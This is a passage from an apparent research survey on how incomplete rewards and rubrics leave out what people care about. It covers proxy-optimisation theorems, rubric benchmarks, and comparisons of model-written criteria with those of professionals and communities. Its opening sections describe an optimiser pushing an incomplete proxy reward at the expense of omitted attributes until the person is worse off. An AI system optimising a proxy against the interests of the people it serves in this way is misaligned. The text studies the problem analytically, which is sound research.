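The second theorem shows that optimisation can push the person's utility below any given level, provided the lowest possible value of an omitted attribute is low enough. This guarantee holds if and only if, for every level of utility, the feasible states at or above that level form a compact set. Roughly, this means that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or undesirable.

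Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the result with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. If none can fall below zero, utility is highest, at 20, with 5 of each. A reward that counts revenue and engagement equally and omits the other two leads to about 7.1 of each and none of the others, for a utility of 14.1. In their simulation, utility rose at first and then fell below its starting level, whichever two attributes the reward included.

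In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth accepts the first theorem but criticises the condition in the second. Neth objects that the lowest possible value may not be low enough to cause harm. In Neth's example, a world has happiness x and beauty y, neither of which can be negative, and 2ˣ + 2ʸ cannot exceed 20. Maximising happiness alone reduces beauty to zero and leaves a total of about 4.25. This is a loss for a world that starts with 3 of each but a gain for one that starts with 2 of each. Neth also objects that the condition excludes any utility function with a limit to how bad things can get.

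Neth proposes a simpler condition, called Actual Balance, which holds when some omitted feature starts above its minimum and every feasible state in which it is at its minimum is worse than the starting state. Together with the first theorem, this implies that full optimisation leaves the person worse off than doing nothing. The second household meets the condition if a meal at which the eldest eats last is worse than its present meals, however short the route. The first household does not meet it, though the robot and its reward are the same. The assumption that every improvement uses something up also depends on the seating, and it fails while the grandmother sits by the door because the same route then improves both features.

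Two remedies work within the model. The robot could keep every omitted attribute unchanged, so that a gain in a suitable reward would also be a gain for the person. This is hard for attributes that nobody has listed. Alternatively, the person could keep revising the reward, each time including the attributes with the highest sensitivity, (∂U/∂sᵢ)/(∂C/∂sᵢ), which is the utility gained per unit of resources used when an attribute increases slightly. If the robot wastes nothing, each revised reward leads to improvement for a while before it needs revising again.

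Neth objects that this requires measuring every attribute and its importance, when the reward was left incomplete because those are hard to measure. Neth more modestly suggests stopping the robot when things get worse and then looking for a better reward. A household could do this without knowing which feature was missing, as long as someone noticed that the grandmother was still waiting for her plate.

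### What missing criteria cost in a rubric

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) directly measures how much a poor rubric worsens judgements. In the study, language models picked the better answer in each of 1,147 pairs with known human preferences. They did this without a rubric, with a rubric they had written themselves, and with one written by human annotators. The annotators saw only the prompt, not the answers, and wrote 2 to 10 yes-or-no criteria for each prompt.

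Seven models picked the preferred answer 39–57% of the time without a rubric, 47–60% with their own rubrics and 73–85% with human rubrics. Zhang and colleagues' headline figure for the gap between human and model rubrics is 27 percentage points, though across the seven models it ranged from 22 to 28 and averaged about 26. The gap comes from the criteria, since each model applied both kinds of rubric in the same way.

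In one example, a user asks how much 120,000 in savings will grow to after 30 years but gives no interest rate. The human rubric checks whether the answer points out the missing rate and asks for it, while the model's rubric checks the arithmetic. Using the model's rubric, the judge rejects an answer that asks for the rate and accepts one that assumes 3%.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the lists item by item. Across five methods of generating rubrics, the model's list included 26% to 54% of the human criteria. The method that included the most started from general criteria that people had chosen. Between 54% and 76% of the generated criteria matched nothing on the human list. The researchers call these hallucinations, but some may be sensible points that the annotators missed, just as the business students in the earlier study missed some of their own objectives.

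Generating more rubrics did not close the gap. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% with 4 sampled rubrics and 46.8% with 32. All the samples come from the same relevance prior, so a criterion the model almost never generates remains rare in a larger sample. Gemini 3 Flash scored 75.4% with only two randomly chosen human criteria, compared with 58.0% with a full rubric of its own.

The gap is probably smaller on ordinary prompts, because Zhang and colleagues chose difficult pairs. In many of them the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident, and model judges had reasoned badly about others.

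RubricBench also can't tell us whose assumptions the models bring. Two annotators wrote criteria for each prompt, and a senior reviewer kept those they agreed on and removed subjective ones. "Serve the eldest first" might well not survive that process. The results show that models miss criteria that these annotators agree on, but a model could miss the same share of what every profession or culture considers relevant. To find a slant, researchers would need separate lists from named groups for the same prompts. (On moral questions, researchers even dispute how incomplete the models' rubrics are.)

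### When a rubric is worse than none

In RubricBench, the models' own rubrics were at least somewhat better than no rubric, but a poor rubric can be worse than none, as Chen and colleagues warn in their survey. Their evidence comes from *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026). *Rethinking Rubric Generation* tested two judges on JudgeBench, using 350 pairs of GPT-4o answers to difficult questions, and on PPE, which has about 10,200 human preferences between chatbot answers. The table gives the percentage of pairs each judge got right.

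| Judge and test | No rubric | Rubric from the prompt alone | Rubric written after seeing sample answers | Refined rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, JudgeBench | 55.6 | 42.9 | 66.8 | 73.3 |
| GPT-4o, PPE | 67.1 | 55.2 | 64.7 | 73.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench | 57.4 | 41.5 | 56.0 | 64.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, PPE | 66.9 | 56.7 | 65.9 | 70.9 |

Rubrics that a model wrote from the prompt alone reduced accuracy by 10 to 16 points. A likely reason is that a judge with a rubric attends mainly to what is on it, and less to unlisted features that it could otherwise have responded to. *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains a similar result this way. On three general benchmarks, GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, averaged 87.0% without rubrics and 78.5% with rubrics it wrote itself. On RubricBench, where first impressions are often wrong, self-written rubrics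 made almost no difference on average across five judges (57.3% with them and 57.4% without).

This explanation fits JudgeBench less well, because GPT-4o's accuracy there was little better than chance even without a rubric, so it had less room to fall. Ties may account for part of the drop. Under Shen and colleagues' scoring rule, an answer wins only if its weighted sum is higher, and two answers by the same model may easily meet the same broad criteria.

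Their refined rubrics address this problem. The model first writes criteria after seeing eight sample answers. If more than two of those answers meet a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones. The program removes near-duplicates and gives less weight to criteria that overlap. It also discards any criterion that favours answers from a small model, Llama 3 8B, over answers from GPT-4o. This last step improves accuracy only to the extent that GPT-4o's answers are better. If GPT-4o regularly leaves out something that people care about and the smaller model includes it, this step removes the criterion that would have revealed the omission.

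Most of these experiments concern judging, but the quality of the list also affects training. Shen and colleagues trained two small chatbots with different kinds of rubrics as rewards. The versions trained on the refined rubrics scored highest on a general test and on the hardest part of HealthBench.

*RubricRAG* (2026) describes a method that gives the model related material to consult before it writes a rubric. The method reduced both missed and invented criteria, but the rubrics that most resembled human ones did not always lead to the best judgements.

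### Learning the criteria from comparisons

Data can correct a model's list of criteria if the model is given them while it is still writing the list. Sun and colleagues showed GPT-OSS-120B pairs of answers with known preferences and asked what criterion would tell the two apart. They used 36,591 comparisons from HelpSteer3, a public collection of human preferences, to build a bank of about 1,000 criteria. A program then learned how much weight to give each criterion and which ones to use for a given prompt. Where the weighted criteria still favoured the wrong answer, or favoured the right one only narrowly, GPT-OSS-120B proposed more criteria. This loop is much like ALGAE's, but it uses pairs of answers instead of pairs of paths.

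The learned criteria raised GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on RubricBench from 59.0% to 82.8%, close to the 83.1% it reached with human rubrics. RubricBench draws some of its examples from HelpSteer3, although the researchers removed overlapping text before training. Asking the model what makes a good response, instead of what separates two responses, lowered the score to 73.5%. Giving all the selected criteria equal weight lowered it to 64.3%, so here the comparisons were needed to weight the criteria as well as to choose them.

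The learned criteria are about as accurate as the human ones, but the two sets give different results on 27% of the pairs, and each is right on about half of those. In one case, a user asked for a polished version of a personal statement for graduate school. The learned criteria favoured an answer with well-organised tips, while the human rubric required the rewritten text itself. The learned criteria also did worse on safety questions (83.8% against 92.5%).

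This method also gives little help to someone with an unusual preference. GPT-OSS-120B still has to propose each criterion, and the program keeps a criterion only if it has a high weight, applies to many prompts or helps with pairs that are difficult for the bank. In data pooled from many people, a criterion that matters to only a few would rarely decide a comparison, so the program would probably discard it.

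## What professionals count as relevant, compared with what models list

Members of a profession are a convenient group to compare with language models, because they share similar training and are used to explaining what they look for. If models reflected a particular profession's outlook, their lists of relevant features would resemble its members' lists more than other people's. Researchers have compared models with dietitians, mathematics teachers, physicians and philosophers. Their findings range from a wide gap to almost none, and much of this variation comes from how strictly they match criteria between lists.

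### Dietitians, teachers and the people they advise

Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, collected criteria for the same chatbot prompts from professionals, lay users and language models. They interviewed five dietitians, who averaged 12 years of experience, and five school mathematics teachers, who averaged eight. They also interviewed ten lay users, half of whom had received nutrition advice and half tutoring. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Flash and two versions of Claude 3.5.

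Each field had three prompts. In one, a person who wants to eat less sugar asks whether a cinnamon cereal is a good breakfast. In another, a student who is stuck on an equation with fractions asks for a hint. People and models first wrote criteria after reading only the prompt, then read three chatbot answers and revised their lists. These are some of the results:

| Prompt | Professional | Lay user | Model |
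|---|---|---|---|
| Is this cereal good for me? | Under 20% of the daily value for added sugar, at least 10% for fibre and for protein | "Detail every ingredient in this cereal", with all the nutrition facts | Includes a detailed assessment of the added sugars and their possible impact |
| What should I eat with Crohn's disease? | Daily fluid goal in ounces is body weight in pounds divided by two | Gives a basic definition of the disease and its impact | Offers clear advice "tailored to a 25-year-old woman with Crohn's disease" |
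| Which diets would help me lose weight? | "Should not include specific diets such as ketogenic or intermittent fasting" | Gives examples of foods high in protein and low in sugar | Advises against "any potentially harmful or unsustainable diet plans" |
| Is my solution right? | "It appears you divided when you should have subtracted" | Points out anything wrong and asks questions "to re-teach" | Includes appropriate notation and step-by-step calculations |

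The dietitians used their training to set thresholds that anyone could check against the cereal box. Lay users wanted information they could follow and use, and some asked whether the food fitted their budget. The models mostly restated the prompt. For example, the prompt about Crohn's disease opens with the user's age, sex and diagnosis, and the model's criterion repeats all three.

When a chatbot answer about weight loss recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling, a dietitian added a criterion that ruled both out. The models' criteria did not flag either diet. The model's criterion and the dietitian's both seem to treat some diets as harmful, but the model's leaves the judge to decide which ones.

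Szymanski and colleagues also counted the criteria by theme. Before seeing any answers, the dietitians wrote an average of 2.6 criteria that called for follow-up questions, while the lay users and the models wrote none. A dietitian wants to know about a client's eating history and state of mind before giving advice. The lay users averaged 1.8 criteria on visual layout and the dietitians none. On dietary information, the models averaged 10 criteria and the dietitians 5. The models' criteria lacked the thresholds, however, which a count by theme does not show.

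In a few cases, a model's requirements were the opposite of what a professional wanted. One model, given the answers first, required an explanation of how refined grains relate to the glycemic index, a measure of how quickly food raises blood sugar, while a dietitian wanted the term left out. A teacher wanted a hint to stop after the first step, while a model called for a breakdown of the later steps. In each pair, the model and the professional treated the same feature as relevant but differed on which value of it was better.

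The professionals also disagreed with one another. One mathematics teacher wrote that an answer about quadratic equations should not describe what the discriminant (the part of the quadratic formula under the square root) does. Another wanted the answer to cover the discriminant's implications.

Professionals' criteria are not always good either. In the last row of the table, two cars set out towards each other from cities 120 miles apart, and the student writes 40t = 60t. The equation should be 40t + 60t = 120, but the teacher's criterion corrects only the algebra that follows. Subtracting would give t = 0, the moment the cars leave. The teacher may have dealt with the equation in another criterion, but a model's list would be no worse for omitting the one in the table.

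Each group had five people, so the counts are only suggestive, and the models date from 2024. The comparison also somewhat favoured the people, because an interviewer asked them what specific information an answer should include, while the models received a short instruction to write one-sentence statements that a judge could mark true or false. Szymanski and colleagues deliberately kept this instruction minimal and acknowledge that more elaborate prompting could produce different criteria.

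Even so, the study suggests that a model's list can reflect the assumptions of whoever wrote the prompt, rather than those of any profession, when it only restates the prompt. If the developer of the meal-serving robot mentions spills and noise, such a model will list spills and noise, and it will include serving order only if the developer thought to mention it.

### How physicians and models weigh the same values

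A list of criteria without weights does not show which one takes priority when two conflict. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, estimated such weights from choices. Their test, VALUEPRISM, consists of 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options. In one, the parents of a premature baby with severe bleeding in the brain want treatment to continue, and the choice is between further intensive care and comfort care.

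The researchers describe each option by four values that medical ethics commonly uses: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (acting in the patient's interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (treating people fairly and sharing resources equitably). An option scores +1 on a value it promotes, −1 on a value it violates and 0 if it does neither. For each value v, Δᵥ is the first option's score minus the second's. The method then assumes that

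log(p / (1 − p)) = w_A Δ_A + w_B Δ_B + w_N Δ_N + w_J Δ_J,

where p is the share of times that a physician or model chooses the first option, and the four w's are the weights to estimate. This is the Bradley–Terry formula used to train chatbots, with each option's score equal to a weighted sum of its four values. In effect, the researchers fitted a small reward model to every physician and every chatbot.

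In an invented case, the first option promotes beneficence and violates autonomy, while the second promotes autonomy and is neutral on everything else. Then Δ_B = 1 − 0 = 1 and Δ_A = −1 − 1 = −2. For a physician with w_B = 0.4 and w_A = 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.4 − 1.0 = −0.6, so the physician would choose the first option about 35% of the time. The fitting procedure starts with the choices across all 50 cases and finds the weights that best explain them.

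To compare one chooser with another, the researchers convert the weights to shares that add up to 100%:

πᵥ = exp(wᵥ/T) / Σᵤ exp(wᵤ/T).

They set T to 0.262, the value at which the method best recovered the known priorities of 500 simulated choosers.

Twenty-five physicians in the United States, most of them recruited through academic medical centres, answered each of 50 cases once. Twelve models, instructed to respond as an experienced physician, answered each case ten times. In 24 cases, neither option received more than 70% of the physicians' votes. A typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of the cases, and its answers varied no more in cases where the physicians were more divided.

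This contrast needs care because it compares disagreement between people with variation within one model. Each physician answered only once and might well give the same answers if asked again. The practical difference is that a patient who dislikes one doctor's priorities can find another doctor, while everyone who uses the same chatbot gets much the same advice.

The estimated priorities, in per cent, look like this for all the physicians together and for four of the models:

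| | Autonomy | Beneficence | Nonmaleficence | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians, pooled | 43.7 | 28.6 | 14.8 | 12.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.2 | 35.5 | 22.2 | 11.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20.5 | 21.8 | 52.6 | 5.1 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 28.6 | 15.8 | 11.1 | 44.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1 | 67.6 | 12.1 | 14.2 |

Chandak and colleagues compared how much each model differed from the physicians as a group with how much individual physicians differed from their colleagues. Eight of the 12 models were within the range that covers 95% of physicians, while GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro were outside it. On this measure, most models resemble a physician with strong opinions, and the models differ from one another about as much as the physicians do.

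But the measure records only distance, not direction. In the researchers' figures for individual physicians, the median weight on autonomy is 34%. All 12 models give it less, and six give it less than any of the 25 physicians does. Autonomy is the top priority for 12 physicians but for none of the models. Models can therefore each pass this test even if they all lean the same way.

Converting the weights to percentages makes small differences between them look big. GPT-5.2's 67.6% for beneficence and 6.1% for autonomy correspond to weights that differ by 0.262 × ln(67.6/6.1), or about 0.63. If one option were one step better on beneficence and the other one step better on autonomy, the formula predicts that GPT-5.2 would choose the first about 65% of the time. But GPT-5.2 gives nearly the same answer every time, so something other than these four weights must determine many of its choices.

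The weights also depend on the labels. GPT-5.2 drafted the cases and labelled the options. Physicians rejected 60 of the 110 drafts they reviewed and changed the labels in 18 of the 50 cases they kept. When eight physicians relabelled the cases without seeing the original labels, pairs of physicians agreed on an average of 59% of the labels. With the new labels, largely the same models were closest to and furthest from the physicians, but only six of the 12 models kept the same top priority.

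In 83% of these physicians' disagreements, one physician thought that an option promoted or violated a value and another thought that the value was not meaningfully involved. The other 17% were about whether the option promoted or violated the value. So even physicians who accept the same four values, and who had helped to build the test, often differ over which of those values a decision involves. This direct evidence about judgements of relevance suggests that physicians don't share a single list of what is relevant.

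The models' written explanations differed from their choices. On average, the explanations mentioned 86% of the values at stake, with the two sides of each dilemma counted equally. A developer who asked these models for a list of relevant values would probably get a balanced one, and the lean away from autonomy would show only in the weights given to those values. A value missing from the formula is harder to detect. The formula has four fixed terms, so if a physician's or model's choices also depended on a fifth consideration, such as the burden on a patient's family, its influence could appear only through the other four.

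Results also change between model versions. In July 2026 the researchers ran the test on GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model. It gave autonomy a weight of 12.0%, about twice that of GPT-5.2 and just inside the physicians' range. The two models' majority recommendations differed in six of the 50 cases.

### When the relevant features are buried in detail

VALUEPRISM's cases state the patient's or family's wishes and leave out background that doesn't affect the choice, so a model never has to identify the wishes as relevant on its own. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models identify relevant features when nothing in the text points to them.

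Six models and members of the public responded to moral dilemmas. Each respondent listed up to five morally relevant features, divided 100 points among them by importance, gave a reason for each, recommended an action and said what further information would help. The answers to the first two tasks amount to a relevance prior with importance weights. In each of two experiments, about 590 other members of the public then read pairs of responses and picked the better one on each task.

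The first experiment used 12 published dilemmas. In one, a technology reviewer finds a company's product "subpar and potentially harmful to users" and wonders whether to say so. That description more or less lists the relevant features. Four of the six models identified relevant features significantly better than the human respondents did, and none did significantly worse.

For the second experiment, the researchers wrote 12 new stories, removed morally loaded words and mixed the relevant facts with irrelevant ones. In one story, a volunteer for a cat rescue inspects a home on a warm day after rain. The details include a wrinkled shirt, boxes on the floor, a passing train, and three thin children in threadbare clothes who try to hug the visitor. The volunteer reports that the home is unsuitable for a cat, and the story ends with the question of what else, if anything, he should do. To answer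 well, a reader has to see that the children matter more than the cat.

On these stories, three models did significantly worse than the public at identifying the relevant features, and the other three did about as well. Kilov and colleagues report differences in log-odds, which are easier to read as win rates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet would win about 53% of comparisons with the human responses on the published dilemmas and 41% on the new stories. For DeepSeek's V3, the rate fell from 54% to 47%. GPT-4o would win 58% on the published dilemmas, but did not differ significantly from people on the new stories. The drops are real but moderate. Once the features were listed, the models gave reasons and reached conclusions about as well as people did.

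It is harder to tell what caused the drop. The new stories were messier than the published ones, but the published ones may also have been in the models' training data. The judges changed too, from mostly North American to mostly British. GPT-4o, one of the six models tested, also rewrote the stories, which may have helped it. The human responses were not typical, because the researchers chose the best of several for each dilemma but took the first response from each model.

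The judges of relevance were lay people, and they rated professional philosophers no higher than the public on any of the five tasks. Either training in moral philosophy doesn't help people spot what matters in an everyday story, or lay judges don't reward the features that philosophers notice. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. The judges' agreement about relevance was also moderate at best. On average, 73% of the judges of a given pair chose the majority option, while coin-flipping would produce a majority of a little over 60% in groups of this size.

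The second experiment is more realistic for a robot, because a kitchen contains hundreds of measurable things and nobody has filtered out the unimportant ones.

### What philosophers list and what models add

Lazar, one of the philosophers behind that study, has since defended a more favourable view. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, reanalysed MoReBench, a test in which professional philosophers wrote criteria for judging answers to moral dilemmas. The public part of the test has 500 dilemmas and 11,450 criteria, about 23 per dilemma, each weighted by importance from −3 to 3. Strong models' answers had met only about 60–75% of the criteria by weight, which looked like poor moral reasoning.

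Zhu and Lazar object that nobody fits every relevant consideration into one answer. A fairer comparison gives the models the task that the philosophers had, which is to write the criteria. The researchers did this for 100 dilemmas and measured coverage, the share of the reference panel's criteria that also appear on the model's list. For one dilemma,

coverage = Σⱼ |wⱼ| mⱼ / Σⱼ |wⱼ|,

where wⱼ is the weight of the philosopher's criterion j, and mⱼ is 1 if a judge model finds the same underlying point on the model's list and 0 otherwise. Averaged over the dilemmas, coverage was 83.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 88.0% for GPT-5.4 and 89.0% for Claude Opus 4.6.

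These figures are far above the 26% to 54% that Zhang and colleagues found in RubricBench, but they may depend as much on the judge as on the models. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, reached 86.2%, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a model with only 3 billion parameters reached 81.2%. Small models may know nearly everything that philosophers consider relevant, as Zhu and Lazar conclude, or the judge may accept loose matches, so that any long and sensible list scores above 80%. Scoring the models' lists against the criteria for a different dilemma would help to decide between these explanations, since a strict judge should then find very few matches.

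A second method in the same paper gives a lower estimate of coverage. The researchers merged similar criteria, converted the text to numerical representations of its meaning and looked for close matches across all 500 dilemmas. They found no close match in the models' lists for 46.5% of the philosophers' points. Zhu and Lazar warn that two criteria can express the same concern in different words, so this figure probably overstates the gap. True coverage presumably lies between 53.5% and 89%, a wide range for a developer deciding whether to trust a model's list.

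The researchers then counted the points that appeared only on the models' lists or only on the philosophers'. They used the 100 dilemmas where the philosophers seemed to have the most unique points, which if anything favours the philosophers. A point counted as unique only if neither the text comparison nor GPT-5.4, which read both full lists, found a counterpart. Across 11 models, 5,748 points were unique to the models and 2,542 to the philosophers, a ratio of 2.26. On average, when one model's list was compared with one philosopher's, the model had about five unique points and the philosopher a little over two.

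In one dilemma, a music journalist must decide whether to write an anniversary feature on a much-loved band after credible allegations against its singer. Only the philosopher's list includes the points that the other band members may be blameless and that another journalist may write the piece if this one refuses. GPT-5.4's list leaves these out but includes two points the philosopher's lacks, that the journalist's lifelong devotion to the band is a possible source of bias and that an editor could be consulted. All four points seem relevant, and each list would be better if it included the two it lacks.

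Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, sorted the unique points by kind. The first five rows of this table are broad categories, and the rest are narrower labels:

| Kind of point | Only on the philosophers' lists | Only on the models' lists |
|---|---|---|
| Framing and practical wisdom | 542 | 2,559 |
| Epistemic humility | 285 | 829 |
| Autonomy, rights and duties | 237 | 397 |
| Harms, benefits and other consequences | 917 | 878 |
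| Obligations and limits of a role | 176 | 173 |
| *Connecting reasoning to conclusion* | 102 | 816 |
| *Distinguishing fact from assumption* | 55 | 371 |
| *Deception or manipulation* | 23 | 185 |
| *Institutional, social or public effects* | 198 | 135 |
| *Career, economic or reputation effects* | 152 | 85 |
| *Relationship or trust effects* | 75 | 57 |

Most of what the models add concerns how to reason about a dilemma rather than what is at stake in it. Framing and epistemic humility (admitting uncertainty and the limits of one's perspective) account for 80% of the models' surplus. Without these two categories, the ratio falls from 2.26 to about 1.4. A criterion such as "connects the considerations to the conclusion" would fit almost any dilemma, and Zhu and Lazar concede that some philosophers would not count such points as moral considerations. The prompt also encouraged such points,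 because it required each criterion to belong to one of five dimensions, two of which were a clear process and a logical process.

The philosophers' unique points more often concern what happens to particular people and institutions, such as damage to a career, a friendship or public trust. The table doesn't show that models tend to overlook such things. Models also contributed 878 consequences that the philosophers had missed, and the table doesn't give the total number of points the philosophers made about careers. If a tenth of all their points were about careers, we would expect careers to make up about a tenth of the points the models missed, even if the models were no more likely to miss careers than other topics.

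### Whether a longer list answers the charge of slant

Zhu and Lazar aimed to show that models are competent, and a rich list of considerations is good evidence of that. It does not show that the models are free of slant, because a model can list many considerations and still favour some people's over others'.

The models' lists are richer partly because they are longer. The prompt asked for at least 20 criteria, and in a random sample of 100 dilemmas, GPT-5.4 wrote about 36 for each, compared with the philosophers' 23. GPT-5.4 also had the highest ratio of unique points, 4.44. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote about as many criteria as the philosophers and had the lowest ratio, 1.63. That is still above 1, perhaps partly because the philosophers repeated themselves. The text comparison merged their 11,450 criteria into 4,787 distinct points.

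Extra criteria that nobody on the panel asked for don't raise coverage, and high coverage of one panel's criteria is weak evidence of high coverage of another's. Suppose two groups each have 20 criteria for the same task and share 15 of them. A model lists all 15, plus four of the first group's remaining five and one of the second group's. It covers 95% of the first group's criteria and 80% of the second's. Pooled coverage is 87.5%, similar to the figures for MoReBench, but that number doesn't show that the model missed four of the five criteria distinctive to the second group. Adding 20 criteria that neither group mentioned would double the length of the model's list without narrowing the gap in coverage between the groups.

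MoReBench has only one panel, made up of professional philosophers. It could show that models leave out considerations that philosophers find relevant, but not that models serve philosophers better than nurses or grandparents.

A longer list can hurt a group whose criteria are on it. In a rubric reward, each criterion's influence is its weight divided by the total weight. If all the weights are equal and five of 23 criteria matter to a household, those five account for 22% of the reward. On a list of 36 they account for 14%, and a chatbot or robot can make up for failing them by doing well on the rest.

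The instructions for writing criteria may matter more than the number of criteria. Under MoReBench's rules, a criterion should reflect "what most good responses would include". Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 check all the philosophers' criteria against this rule and rewrite those that failed, with Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewing the changes. This process changed 44% of the criteria, and the average score of 13 models' answers rose from 70.9% to 89.3%. One original criterion required an answer to explain that refusing medication leaves the user's therapist "with an unclear path forward". The new version requires only the practical implications of declining medication.

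This is a reasonable correction to the benchmark, because the philosophers had agreed to write general criteria and often didn't. Some of their criteria also combined several demands, which made them hard to meet for reasons unrelated to moral insight. But the rule favors whatever most people would mention and removes the specific criteria that distinguish one person's view of relevance from another's. Under the same rule, "Serves the eldest guest first" could easily become "Considers the order in which guests are served", and a robot would pass if it considered the order but served the eldest guest last.

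## What cultures and communities count as relevant, compared with what models list

People mostly learn what counts as relevant in their culture or community by living in it, rather than from courses and colleagues as members of a profession do. They may never have had a reason to write it down, so researchers who want to compare their view of relevance with a model's first have to get them to describe it.

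### Six objects and the people who use them

For *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) worked with ten blind and low-vision people in the United Kingdom, nine people from Tamil Nadu and eight from Kerala, two neighbouring states in southern India. Each group discussed two familiar objects. For the blind and low-vision group, these were the guide cane and the braille notetaker, an electronic device for writing and reading notes by touch. The Tamil Nadu group discussed the mridangam, a drum, and pallanguzhi, a board game in which players move seeds or shells between pits. The Kerala group discussed the Kasavu saree and the Chundan Vallam, a long racing boat.

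In hour-long online workshops, participants went through 10 or 16 pictures of each object (blind participants heard descriptions). They said whether each picture could represent the object to the public, and why, and then discussed which criteria mattered most. The researchers turned these discussions into a rubric of 5 to 10 yes-or-no criteria per object. They also had GPT-4o write a rubric for each object from a short prompt such as "A photo of a guide cane". These are some of the differences:

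| Object | Community rubric | GPT-4o's rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Braille notetaker | No laptop-like devices with a screen; braille in cells of two columns and three or four rows | "Includes a screen or output display for visual feedback"; rows of raised dots |
| Guide cane | Straight handle, white sections, a tip at the bottom | White with a "distinctive red band near the bottom" |
| Mridangam | Black disc on both drumheads; drum lying on its side; no intricate patterns | Barrel shape, two drumheads, straps; "possibly with minimal decorative carvings" |
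| Pallanguzhi | Two or three rows of at least five pits; teak board | Two rows of exactly seven pits; "traditional or cultural motifs or designs" |
| Chundan Vallam | Plain wooden bow; oarsmen in pairs with one paddle each | "Colorful flags or cloth"; a river or backwater; rowers in traditional dress |
| Kasavu saree | Off-white cotton, gold border of medium width, visible pleats, no heavy embellishment | White or cream, golden border, traditional drape, cotton or silk |

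GPT-4o made different mistakes on the notetaker and the drum. Both notetaker rubrics treat a screen as relevant, but GPT-4o required one, while the blind participants, who can't use it, ruled it out. For the drum, GPT-4o omitted the black disc that gives the instrument its tone, which the participants in that case considered relevant. The researchers checked 50 new pictures of the drum from five image generators, and every picture from four of the generators lacked the disc. A reward built from GPT-4o's list would not have penalised those pictures for the missing disc.

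GPT-4o's saree rubric came closest to the community's criteria. Johnson and colleagues describe the overlap as substantial, though the model's list touches on only three of the five criteria: colour and border, fabric, and drape. It omits heavy embellishment and sarees that could be mistaken for a tablecloth.

GPT-4o seems to have associated the Indian objects with decoration. Its rubrics called for flags or cloth on the boat and motifs on or around the game board, and they allowed carvings on the drum. The participants wanted a plain bow and a plain drum, and they cared a good deal about whether someone could use the pictured object. For the British cane, GPT-4o's rubric ruled out "extraneous decorations". This difference between the Indian and British objects could reflect the view of someone who knows the Indian objects mainly from travel pictures, but with six objects and one rubric for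 each, it could also be chance.

The study can't establish whose assumptions GPT-4o's lists reflect. Requiring "visual feedback" looks like a sighted person's assumption, but the researchers collected no criteria from sighted people, or from people who had never seen a snake boat race. They found that the lists fit the communities they studied badly for some objects, but they didn't test whether the lists fit anyone else better. Some of the mismatch may be due to GPT-4o lacking information about unfamiliar objects, and a list made without that information wouldn't serve any group well.

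The comparison was also uneven because participants reacted to pictures, including bad ones, while GPT-4o received only the prompt. Seeing bad pictures is probably why participants ruled out candy stripes in their cane rubric. The researchers sampled only one rubric per object from GPT-4o, a model released in 2024. They recruited participants partly through their own networks and do not claim that the results hold for whole communities.

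The community rubrics are also selective. Participants disagreed with one another on a third of the pictures, and on 10 of the 16 pictures of pallanguzhi. The researchers left out highly contested criteria, such as whether a cane may have red tape on it. A red band often signals that the user is deaf as well as blind, and GPT-4o's rubric required it. Blind participants consistently preferred notetakers with a braille keyboard, which fits their campaign for investment in accessible technology, but the final rubric also accepts an ordinary keyboard. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that keeping only the agreed criteria can reproduce the dominant view within a community.

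Language models can misapply a community's criteria even when they are given them. When GPT-4o applied the community rubrics to 300 new pictures, its overall verdicts matched a researcher's for 78% to 88% of the pictures, depending on the object. The two agreed only 39% of the time on whether the braille formed valid cells. The researcher accepted none of the 50 pictures of the racing boat, while GPT-4o accepted 17%. Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge*, found a similar weakness in newer models. Native speakers of Egyptian and Iraqi Arabic wrote rubrics for 103 questions and graded the answers. Five language models graded the same answers and erred mainly on criteria that left the cultural knowledge implicit. "Serves guests in the proper order" would be a criterion of this kind.

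### Which relations count

A rubric records what someone treats as relevant in one task. Cultural psychologists have looked for a more general habit of noticing some kinds of relation before others. In their triad task, a person sees three words, such as "seagull", "sky" and "dog", and picks the two that go together. Pairing the seagull with the dog gives priority to a shared category, animals, while pairing it with the sky gives priority to a relation between particular things. Both answers are correct and the instructions favour neither, so the person has to judge which relation is more relevant.

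Psychologists connect this choice to a broader contrast between analytic thinking, which separates an object from its surroundings and relies on categories and rules, and holistic thinking, which attends to the whole scene and the relations within it. On average, Western participants pair more often by category and East Asian participants by relation, though the averages also differ between provinces within China.

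In an early test, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 ten triads mixed with ten filler items, and repeated the test ten times (*The Cultural Psychology of Large Language Models*). The models chose the relational pair 87% and 85% of the time. The task has no fixed human norm, but both figures are higher than the averages for most Chinese provinces in an earlier study. If an American company's models simply reproduced American habits of thought, we would expect low figures.

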